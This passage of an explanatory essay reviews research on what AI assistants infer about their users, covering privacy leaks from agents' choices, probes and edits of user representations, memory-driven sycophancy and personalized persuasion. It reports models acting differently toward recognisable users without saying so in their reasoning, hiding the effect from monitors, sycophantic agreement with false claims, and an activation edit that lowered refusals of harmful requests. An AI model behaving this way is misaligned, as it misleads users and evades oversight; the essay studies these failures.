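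More than 94% of the reworded questions avoided linking the user to sensitive information, but they didn't always stay close to what she had asked. On a measure of similarity in meaning where identical texts score 1, they averaged between 0.38 and 0.59 against the original questions, depending on the model and its setup. A general question also tends to get a general answer. A user who asks how people in debt should decide whether to quit will learn less than one who gives her savings and monthly repayments. Rewording therefore works best for details that don't affect the answer.

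### What ordinary text gives away

Leaving out a sensitive fact doesn't help much if the rest of the message implies it. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models people's Reddit posts and asked them to infer attributes such as location, income and sex. About 85% of GPT-4's first guesses matched the labels that human readers had assigned. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about waiting to make a hook turn, an unusual manoeuvre that drivers make in Melbourne. The commuter never names the city, but a model that knows Melbourne's traffic rules can infer it.

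Several such guesses together can identify a person. Suppose an anonymous user lives in a town of 100,000 adults. Identifying her takes $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits of information. Her sex gives 1 bit, an age band that covers one adult in eight gives 3 bits, and a job that one adult in 200 does gives 7.6 bits. If these facts are unrelated, they leave about 31 candidates. One more detail that fits one person in thirty, such as a recent move from abroad, could be enough to identify her.

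Errors accumulate in the same way. If the three guesses are independent and each has an 85% chance of being right, all three are right only 61% of the time. Someone who relies on them may therefore identify the wrong person, who could be harmed without ever having used the assistant.

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *User awareness in frontier models* that current models can identify some authors from their writing style alone. This is often unnecessary because the software supplies the user's identity. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, puts the user's account email address in the model's context. If the user is well known, the model can also use her name to recall what it learned about her in training. Given famous people's names and professional backgrounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled specific public achievements for 61% to 71% of them.

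Zhong and colleagues gave two Claude models tasks in which the user's identity should not matter, and repeated them with 280 different user identities. When the user appeared to be a prominent person in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had said it would. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10.

These average effects are small, but they were larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious than it was with members of the general public. Most people don't have a public record like hers for a model to draw on.

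Claude's written reasoning mentioned a recognisable user in fewer than 1% of these trials, so anyone monitoring it would usually have missed the effect. In a comparison of 24 models, some older ones, including GLM-4.6 (64% of cases) and Claude Opus 4.5 (30%), mentioned the user much more often. The rate was below 3% in the latest GPT and Claude models, although the user's identity still changed their behaviour. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

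*Language Models Model Us*, an earlier forum post, argues that a model's ability to infer things about authors would also help a future AI that set out to deceive people. To keep up a deception, the AI would need to know what its listener already believes, because it would lose her trust if it made a claim she found implausible. The argument assumes that the AI already has a reason to deceive.

### Does the model form a picture of its user?

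Staab and colleagues asked their models to guess personal attributes. An assistant might not make such guesses when a user only asks how to descale a kettle. To find out whether it does, researchers train probes, usually linear ones, on the model's activations.

They start with many conversations in which they know, for example, whether the user is a man or a woman. For each one they record the activations at a single point in the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a list $h$ of 4,096 numbers. They then choose a weight for each number, written together as $w$, and a constant $b$, so that

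$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 when the user is a woman and close to 0 when the user is a man. Finally, they test the probe on new conversations.

Suppose there were only two activations, $h = (2, -1)$, with weights $w = (1.5, 0.5)$ and constant $b = -0.5$. The weighted sum would be $3 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 2$, which the probe would convert to an 88% chance that the user is a woman. Because a linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, it can't do much computation of its own. An accurate probe therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model has already inferred the user's gender.

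TalkTuner, a research prototype from 2024, used probes of this kind to show users what Llama 2 Chat, an open model, appeared to infer about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A dashboard beside the chat window displayed these inferences and updated them as the user typed. If a user overrode one, the software altered the model's activations to change its answers. In a small user study, participants liked seeing the inferences, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control.

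TalkTuner's probes were 94% to 98% accurate. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) reports 100% accuracy for probes of demographic attributes in three other small models when users introduced themselves at the start of a conversation.

Garg re-examined the demographic study, TalkTuner, in October 2026 and found that the text alone could explain its scores. A simple classifier that counted short sequences of text in the conversations identified the demographic attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy, and it did as well with only the user's side. TalkTuner's probes for these attributes all scored within the margin of error of this classifier.

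The task was easy because language models wrote the users' messages to reveal the attribute. If a simulated user mentions picking up her grandchildren, a program that counts words can guess that she is older than 25.

Garg proposes judging a probe by how much it improves on the text:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

The floor is the accuracy of the simple text classifier, and the ceiling is the best accuracy achievable from the full input, which is at most 1. If the floor is measured at 0.95, the ceiling is 1 and the probe scores 0.97, the probe recovers 40% of the gap. But if the classifier's true accuracy is 0.97, the probe recovers nothing. When the floor is this high, a small error in measuring it can change whether there seems to be a user model.

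Some probes trained to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true do much better on this test. After training only on comparisons between numbers, they were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. A text classifier with the same training did no better than chance on the translations, so the probes must have found something other than the wording of the statements.

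Researchers could apply the same idea to user probes by training them on one kind of conversation and testing them on another. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama 2 Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. This lower baseline would make it easier to tell whether a probe had found something beyond the wording.

TalkTuner's accuracies therefore leave the question open. Its controls are separate evidence, because they changed the model's answers by changing its activations.

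Probes trained on obvious cues also do badly on natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues followed the approach of *Reading Between the Prompts* and trained probes on messages that opened with an explicit cue about the user. On similar messages, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On natural conversations, where they had to predict what the model had inferred about the user, they scored only 0.39 to 0.43.

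Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 there. A model may therefore represent a user who has said she is a woman quite differently from one it only infers is a woman. If so, a dashboard built on obvious examples could show a user the wrong guesses in an ordinary conversation.

### Changing what the model believes

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Belief self-distillation, which Holmov and colleagues used to edit a model's guesses about its user, can show whether the model uses that information.

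One matrix, $A$, reads the 128-number summary $v$ from the activations $h$ at the end of a conversation. A second matrix, $B$, adds this summary to the activations $h_2$ of another copy of the model, which has not seen the conversation:

$$v = Ah, \qquad h_2' = h_2 + Bv.$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, until both copies give each answer to multiple-choice questions about the user roughly the same probability.

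To change the model's inference about a user's gender, Holmov and colleagues compared the average summary for users the model classified as men with the average for those it classified as women. They then pushed the model's activations along the difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushes like these flipped 78% of the model's answers about the chosen attribute. The same procedure flipped only 21% when applied to the original activations, without the compression.

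Both kinds of push were the same size, so the gap comes from their direction. Conversations with men and women may differ in topic and phrasing as well as gender, and a simple average of the activations mixes these differences. Training on the model's own answers seems to pick out the part that affects what it says about the user.

Garg's text classifier can't show this, because it predicts the user's gender from their words alone and gives no evidence of how the model arrives at its answers.

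Llama-3.1-8B normally refused 98% of a set of harmful requests. When Holmov and colleagues pushed its estimate of the user's intentions from hostile towards harmless, it refused 62% of the same requests. Pushing its estimate of the user's gender affected refusals about as little as a random push did.

The model also represented harmless intentions, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly manner along much the same internal direction. It seems to combine them into one rough estimate of whether the user is well disposed. It might therefore represent a frustrated user who complains about its mistakes as slightly more dangerous, though Holmov and colleagues did not test this.

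They also found a default user. In all three models they studied, the average summary described someone male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and harmless, although only "harmless" was a confident guess. The average probably reflects the conversations in the study, many of which came from a public collection of chatbot logs. But it suggests that a model may make assumptions about a user even when it has no information about her, so deleting an assistant's information about a woman in Lagos could lead it to treat her more like a European man.

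The edits worked less well in the other two models, where they beat edits to the original activations by 23 and 13 percentage points. In one of them, Qwen3-8B, even random edits flipped 27% of the answers. All three models are small, and Holmov and colleagues edited only one layer of each.

The researchers picked 13 attributes in advance and offered fixed answers, so the model had to favour one answer even if it had not inferred that attribute. They also trained the summary on the same kind of question they used to measure the flips, so the change in refusals is more convincing evidence than the 78%.

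It is also unclear whether the summary contains conclusions or evidence. It might record that the user is a woman, or that she mentioned her pregnancy, leaving the second copy of the model to infer her gender. This makes little difference to her privacy, because the answer changes either way. But it matters to an engineer who wants to remove the model's belief about her gender, since the model could infer it again from any remaining evidence.

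Other methods describe a model's activations in words, so they don't need a fixed list of questions. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), for example, reports that a decoder trained on a model's activations can accurately recover attributes of the user. The decoder can also reveal things the model leaves out when asked about itself, such as its use of a secret hint.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method used at Anthropic. One copy of a model turns activations into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to include much of what the activations contain. The descriptions mentioned user traits implied by the text, such as gender or occupation.

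Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used these descriptions to investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, where the model replied in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The user's mention of vodka was the most obvious cue, but references to Russian appeared in the descriptions before that point, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

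The cause was in the training data. Some prompts had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language, and from these the model learned to look for signs of a user's first language. The user had not mentioned hers and could not see the model's guess, but that guess determined the language of the reply.

The descriptions can also invent details. A description of activations from a text about a dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, especially when the same theme recurred at several points in the text. A developer can use such a tool to notice that a model may have formed a belief about its user, but still needs an independent test to confirm it.

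### What an agent's choices reveal

Outsiders can learn about a user from her assistant's actions, even if they can't see its memory or activations. An agent is an assistant that acts for its user, for example by booking, buying or negotiating. If something it knows about her changes how it acts, its actions carry information about her. In the example of the eight career plans, if the agent always acts on the right plan, anyone who sees which plan it acts on and knows how it chooses gains three bits of information about her.

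*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an outsider can learn about a user from how their agent behaves. The method, UMPeek, sends the agent ordinary requests that never ask for private information, then infers facts about the user from the choices those requests left open. For example, if an agent keeps choosing vegetarian food when nobody has specified a diet, its user is probably a vegetarian.

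Li and colleagues scored the inferred facts with a version of F1, so missed facts and false ones both lowered the score. UMPeek scored 0.62 across four benchmarks, while the best of seven earlier methods scored 0.10. On commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, UMPeek averaged 0.50, compared with 0.18 for the best alternative.

The tests on commercial services used invented users and only 20 facts per service, all of which the service was known to have stored. They show that the leak exists in real products, but not how often it exposes real people. The leak also requires an outsider who can send the agent several requests, as a shop or a colleague might.

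Li and colleagues tried three defences, two of which screened each answer before the agent sent it. With one of these screens in place, UMPeek still recovered about 65% as much after 16 follow-up requests as it did with no defence. With the other, it recovered about 90% as much. An answer that looks harmless by itself can still help someone identify a fact when they combine it with other answers.

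The third defence worked out what the agent would have chosen without any information about the user, and held back choices that differed too much. This further reduced what UMPeek could recover, but made the agent less useful. On one benchmark of personalized questions, the agent scored 0.48 with this defence, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 with the other two. No setting that Li and colleagues tried both stopped the leak and kept the agent's full performance.

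A better filter could remove choices that reveal something about the user without helping her. But if she wants vegetarian food and the agent orders it from a restaurant, the restaurant will learn what she eats, and the agent can't prevent this without ordering her the wrong meal. Formal privacy guarantees can limit how much an observer learns, but anyone who sees a useful choice will still learn something from it. When an assistant only advises its user, nobody else sees its choices. The leak becomes a problem when the assistant starts to deal with shops, employers and other people's agents on her behalf.

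## Does knowing the user make an AI more sycophantic?

What an assistant knows about its user can make its answers less accurate, even if nobody else sees them. Suppose a woman who wants to quit her job asks how long her savings would last. An assistant that remembers how badly she wants to leave may give her an overly optimistic estimate. One that knows only her savings and repayments doesn't know which answer she wants, though it could still lean towards what most people like to hear.

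As with the eight plans, a model can mirror a user's view only if its information about her reveals that view. More information makes mirroring possible, but not inevitable. Even if the information shows exactly what she hopes to hear, the model can still tell her that the money will run out in March.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery that protects the user's good opinion of themselves. Some of it requires no information about the user, since an assistant can tell everyone that they did nothing wrong. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint, which can occur without explicit agreement. For example, a model might answer a conservative user's neutral question about taxes with a conservative slant, mirroring a view that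 the question didn't express. It is hard to say when such mirroring becomes excessive, because fitting an explanation to someone's outlook is also a normal part of personalization.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and colleagues had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided that all ten posters were in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and in a sample of 300 its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

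Each model answered with no context, after unrelated ChatGPT-generated conversations, after a student's real conversations, and with a memory profile extracted from those real conversations. The first column shows how often the model was sycophantic without context, and the others show the change from that rate in percentage points. "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Model | No context | Unrelated conversations | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
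|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1 (n.s.) | +2 (n.s.) | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | −6 (n.s.) |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | +5 (n.s.) | +3 (n.s.) |

With a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user about three quarters of the time. The profile came from the conversations, so it should have added no new information about the student. But the prompt also instructed models with a profile to personalize their answers, which may explain part of the difference. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information. In the two models where they checked, agreement did not vary significantly with how accurately the model could describe a student's personality.

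The unrelated conversations contained nothing about the student, but they still made three models more agreeable. For Llama 4 Scout, the increase was more than half as large as the increase from real conversations. That model also wrote gibberish after some long contexts. The researchers excluded those responses, so its figures for both kinds of conversation come from fewer students.

To test perspective sycophancy, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explain a policy on each of ten political topics, both with and without a student's conversations as context. The students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their politics. They rated the two versions differently about half the time, but on average the conversations did not bring the explanations closer to their views.

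The explanations did shift toward students' political views when the model could tell what those views were. Students said that Claude Sonnet 4 guessed their politics at least somewhat accurately in 45% of cases, and GPT 4.1 Mini in 71%. Compared with cases where the model made no guess, explanations with a very accurate guess were closer to the student's views by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.25 points for GPT 4.1 Mini. We would expect this if a model can mirror only the views it detects. But the study did not randomly assign students to reveal their politics, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

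### This user or any user?

The advice test depends on the forum's verdicts, some of which are debatable. In one scenario, a person keeps finding a friend's hair in the food and asks her to wear a hairnet while cooking. If a model's answer sides with this person, that may reflect a different judgment from Reddit's rather than sycophancy.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when it is inappropriate. Its test set, SycoDrift, contains 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented user. Each message has a label for whether its claim is false, contested or impossible to verify. A grading model rates each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags any answer that doesn't challenge a claim that needed correction. The grader matched the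 majority human label on 92% of 299 examples.

Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before their message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The rate rose in every model, by as little as 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a very different user raised it by only 0.35 points, which was not significant. About 95% of the effect therefore came from the profile matching the user.

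Matching the profile to the message may make a model agree more partly because the user's claim looks better founded. The researchers wrote each message to suit its user, so a user described as a keen herbalist might make a false claim about a herb. A model could give that claim more credit because she seems experienced, rather than to please her.

Long conversations had a different effect. About 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, so length alone did not make these models more sycophantic. A conversation of the same length with the user who then asked the question raised it by 1.7 points, and one with a different user raised it by 2.2, so the rise did not depend on knowing the user. Chatting about someone's life seems to make a model slightly more agreeable towards whoever asks next.

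The attitude a user signals in the message itself may matter more than either. Models given no user profile agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose authors seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those whose authors seemed open to it. The two groups contained different messages, so other differences between them may have contributed.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* uses another method to separate general sycophancy from sycophancy specific to a user's profile. It tested 1,000 questions that had drawn sycophantic answers, each under 20 personalization conditions. The sycophancy was general for 57.8% of the questions and specific to a profile for only 5.5%. But reversing the preference in the user's profile, from favouring A to favouring B, flipped 94.8% of the answers to the opposite side.

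These findings are compatible. A particular model may give a sycophantic answer about whether to rent or buy a home no matter who asks. The user's stated preference then determines which option the answer favours.

### Where the readiness to agree comes from

OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of sycophancy. A common explanation for sycophancy in general is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and models learn this from their choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this preference in three collections of human choices between answers. The preferred answer was usually about as agreeable as the rejected one. When they differed, the more agreeable answer won more often. Its margin, as a share of all comparisons, was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

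People were often right to prefer agreement, because the user's claim was true. When the user made a false moral or interpersonal claim, the margin in favor of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for answers, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Human feedback can therefore reward agreement with false claims, but how much depends on who gives the feedback and what they think they are judging. The researchers examined these choices but did not train a model on them.

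The researchers did train a model to test another possible source of sycophancy, the rubrics that tell an AI judge how to score answers. Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, that they had picked as likely to favour sycophancy. Their prompt to Opus didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

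The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with each rubric and with one that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral one. The difference was small but went the same way for all 20 values, whereas it went both ways for 20 values chosen at random. One of the random rubrics, for "context-awareness", rewarded answers that fitted the user's evident worldview, so a model could score well on it only by inferring that worldview.

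### When memory supplies the opinion

A SycoDrift message contains the user's claim, so a model can mirror it without a profile. Memory can make a larger difference when the question is neutral, because it may be the model's only evidence of what the user thinks.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions of this kind, with stored memories of a user's beliefs or traits. The median model failed on 97% of the questions. GPT-5.2 did best and still failed on 59%.

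These rates are high partly because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that would make models fail, then kept the ones that worked. They also asked each question three times and counted a failure if any answer was sycophantic. On a single try, GPT-5.2 failed on 36% of the questions. If its failures were independent, it would fail at least once in three tries on $1 - 0.64^3 \approx 74\%$ of them. The actual figure is lower because it tended to fail repeatedly on the same questions.

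When Pulipaka and colleagues switched memory off for five models, the average failure rate fell to about 30%. Some of the remaining failures may be artefacts, because the judging model still saw the memories and could count a coincidental match as a failure. In a second control, on 50 questions, the researchers replaced each user's memories with those from another sample. Failure rates across the models tested fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. Most of the failures therefore depended on what the memories contained, rather than just on having memories in the context.

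### How memory loses the correction

Suppose the woman tells her assistant that her savings will last a year, and it shows her that they will last five months. A memory system might record only that she has a year's savings, losing the correction. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of loss with a benchmark called MIST.

MIST starts with questions about science, medicine and morals that have known answers. A simulated user insists on a mistaken view, such as that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA (it pairs with thymine), and a simulated assistant politely corrects the user. The model under test then gets the original question, along with either the full conversation or only the memories that a commercial service extracted from it. MIST measures how often the model switches to the user's mistaken answer on questions it answered correctly with no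 context. The table shows the results for moral questions, where people had largely agreed on which action was right.

| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

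On science and medicine the rates were much lower. GPT-5.2's rose from 1.5% with the full conversation to 4.3% with Mem0.

The extraction step seems to cause much of the problem. In a further test on the moral questions, Bensal and colleagues put either the extracted memories or the full conversation into the same minimal prompt. The sycophancy rate was 27.7% with the memories and 12.6% with the conversation. The wording of the prompt also mattered, since the rate for the full conversation rose to 21.4% when they put it in the prompt normally used for memories.

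Mem0 mostly stored what the user had said, not the assistant's replies. Its sycophancy rate was therefore almost the same whether the assistant had firmly rejected the user's view (42.1%) or endorsed it (43.7%). With Zep, which kept more of the assistant's replies, rejection lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. If the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%, because the correction was then in the user's own words.

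Giving a model the full conversation produced less sycophancy than giving it the memories, even though the conversation contains more information about the user. With Jain's students, a short profile likewise increased agreement more than the conversations behind it in three of the five models. This complicates the case for data minimization. Mem0 added the least text of the three services, an average of 47 tokens per moral conversation, and caused the most sycophancy. But its brevity was probably not the cause. When Bensal and colleagues replaced the memories with summaries of many different lengths, length made little consistent difference, and summaries of every length produced less sycophancy than the extracted memories. It matters more whether the record keeps the correction along with the mistake.

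The same reliance on memory can also help. When the simulated user had been right and the model would have been wrong, Mem0's memories moved the model to the correct moral answer 87% of the time.

### Why the numbers differ

These studies report effects ranging from a few percentage points to failure rates near 100%, partly because they use different units. The 45% that Jain's group reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a rise in percentage points, from 30% to about 75%. A relative increase of 45% would bring the model to only 43.5%. In SycoDrift, a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement with claims about the nature of AI from 18.9% to 30.5%, which is 11.6 points or a relative increase of 61%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in MIST, the change from 1.6% to 40.2% is 39 points, or a 25-fold increase.

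The studies also measure different things. SycoDrift excludes warranted agreement. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* scores how far an answer drifts towards the user's preferences, compared with an answer to the same question without personal information. On its 100-point scale, where a lower score means more drift, the average for 13 models fell from about 87 to 25 when they were given a user profile and memories. Some of that drift may be good personalization, since a person who hates cities should perhaps get different advice about where to live.

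The studies also differ in how closely the stored information relates to the question. The students in Jain's study had real conversations, mostly about coursework, writing and everyday matters, and the advice questions had little to do with them. The other studies relied largely or entirely on synthetic conversations and memories, and PersistBench selected combinations that made models fail. Such benchmarks can show that a failure is possible and what triggers it, but not how often it happens to real users. Jain's study is small, and its researchers built their own memory profiles because they couldn't test the commercial ones directly.

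A model can also do well on one test and badly on another. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with a memory profile in Jain's study, but GPT-5.2 adopted the user's mistaken moral view 41% of the time with Mem0. The newest models in these studies include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

### What the remedies cost

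Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0. The first added a warning to the prompt that memories may be opinions or misconceptions. The second made Mem0 extract memories from the assistant's messages as well as the user's. The third replaced the extracted memories with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation. The researchers used a separate test to check whether these changes made the system worse at recalling facts from long dialogues.

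| Change to Mem0 | Sycophancy on moral questions | Correct on the recall test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning in the prompt | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's messages included | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summaries | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Two of the three remedies improved recall as well as reducing sycophancy, but the test did not measure personalization, which also requires using recalled facts to help the user. The researchers had to label the assistant's messages as the user's in order to include them, and Mem0 then tended to store the mistake and its correction together as one contradictory opinion of the user's. A better version would record who said what. The summaries could not replace old information with new, so they would probably become less reliable as contradictory claims built up over months.

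The simplest remedy is to retrieve fewer memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave the model only memories whose wording was very similar to the question, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%. But on 100 questions that a model should answer with the help of memory, failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%, so the assistant lost nearly all the benefit of remembering.

Having a second language model choose the relevant memories did much less damage, raising those failures from 19% to 27%, but it left sycophancy almost unchanged, probably because an opinion about a subject looks relevant to any question on that subject. Harmful memories are also hard to identify in advance. When Bensal's group trained small classifiers to predict which memories would make a model abandon a correct answer, most did only modestly better than chance.

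Developers can instead prompt the model to separate facts from opinions. Pulipaka's group used automated trial and error to improve such a prompt. The final version instructed the model to use only relevant memories and never treat the user's beliefs as established truth. On average, it struck a good balance between limiting sycophancy and keeping memory useful, but mostly because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded well to it. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick remained highly sycophantic.

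Asking the model to first consider whether it needs the personal information also helps only partly. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, this step raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for leaving out irrelevant personal details from 15.6 to 91.0 out of 100. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting sycophancy from 20.3 to 48.0, but that model scored 99.5 when it had no personal information. So a model can stop mentioning what it knows about a user and still lean towards her preferences.

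Jain and colleagues suggest that a model could detect its own sycophancy by comparing its answer with one written without the user's context. The second answer about the woman's savings would still need her bank balance and repayments, so the system should leave out only her wish to quit. If the estimate drops from nine months to five, her wish had raised the first estimate. The system would have to generate the answer twice and recognise which parts of the context are wishes.

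The assistant needs to remember the wish for other questions, though deleting it would be simpler. The wish should affect which plans the assistant explores with her, but not its estimate of how long her money will last. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests this kind of judgement with tasks in which an agent should ignore a memory, limit its influence, update it or use it.

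## Does knowing the user give an AI more influence over them?

An assistant that overstates how long the woman's savings will last leads her towards a choice she already prefers. A company could also use what its assistant knows about her to lead her towards one she didn't intend to make, such as taking out an expensive loan. Researchers disagree about how much this knowledge would help. Some experiments suggest that a few facts about a person make an AI much more persuasive, but in the largest experiment, such facts added less than half a percentage point to its persuasive effect.

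### Changing a mind, an action or a relationship

The assistant could change her attitude by convincing her that the loan is sensible, or her behaviour by getting her to sign the agreement. Over months, it could also become the adviser she trusts most, so that she stops asking her sister or her bank. Most studies measure attitudes, usually by asking people how far they agree with a statement before and after a conversation. Some only measure how persuasive people found a message, which is weaker evidence because people can admire an argument without changing their minds.

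Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that changes in attitude poorly predicted changes in behaviour. They recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models try to persuade some of them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Conversations lasted about seven minutes. Persuasive conversations, compared with those about a neutral subject, raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

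Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the AI's effect on attitudes was almost uncorrelated with its effect on petition signatures (a correlation of 0.05). In the second study, which compared eight strategies, prompting the AI to give information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

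Even if personal information barely changes attitudes, it could still change what people do. It could also help someone decide whom to approach by showing who already agrees but hasn't acted. Experiments on tailored arguments don't measure that advantage.

### An 81% rise, compared with what?

The best-known evidence that tailoring arguments makes them more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

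When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher. The corresponding increase in probability is smaller. For example, a debater with a 20% chance of success (odds of one to four) would then have a 31% chance.

The 81.2% is relative to debates between two people without personal data. It therefore combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the facts. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were already 21.9% higher than the human debaters', though this difference was not significant. Dividing one result by the other isolates the contribution of the personal data:

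$$\frac{1.812}{1.219} \approx 1.49.$$

This is a rise of about 49% in the odds, which the original article described as significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%, so the experiment is compatible with the facts making no difference or more than doubling the odds.

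### Matched, generic and mismatched messages

In earlier experiments, reported in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular personality traits. One iPhone ad was for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Across seven studies with 1,788 people, 20 of the 33 effects they tested were significant and in the expected direction.

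Most of these tests compared an ad that suited the reader with one meant for somebody else. An extravert may prefer the ad for extraverts because it is especially persuasive to them, or just because they dislike the other one. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which used real Facebook ads, also reports that people rated an ad as more persuasive when it matched how open they were to new experiences.

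Only the last study by Matz and colleagues included generic ads. ChatGPT wrote an ad for each of 297 people based on their most pronounced trait, which the researchers had measured months earlier. Participants said how much they would pay for a weekend in Rome and a pair of trainers, but didn't have to buy either. Those who first saw a tailored ad for the trip said they would pay $117 more than those who first saw a generic one, on a scale that went up to $2,000. For the trainers, the difference was $5 and not statistically significant.

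In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) compared generic, tailored and wrongly tailored messages. In two studies with about 650 Americans each, participants read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could share a real ten-cent bonus among those charities. Either people or GPT-4.5 wrote the posts. Tailored posts suited the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, while wrongly tailored posts suited someone with a different profile.

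Tailored posts raised no more than generic ones in the first study. In the second, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, against 11.1% for generic posts, a gain of about a quarter of a cent. The AI's posts were the same in both studies, so the change doesn't show that it had become better at tailoring. Because donations to all the charities came from the same ten-cent bonus, the gain may reflect people choosing a different charity rather than giving more.

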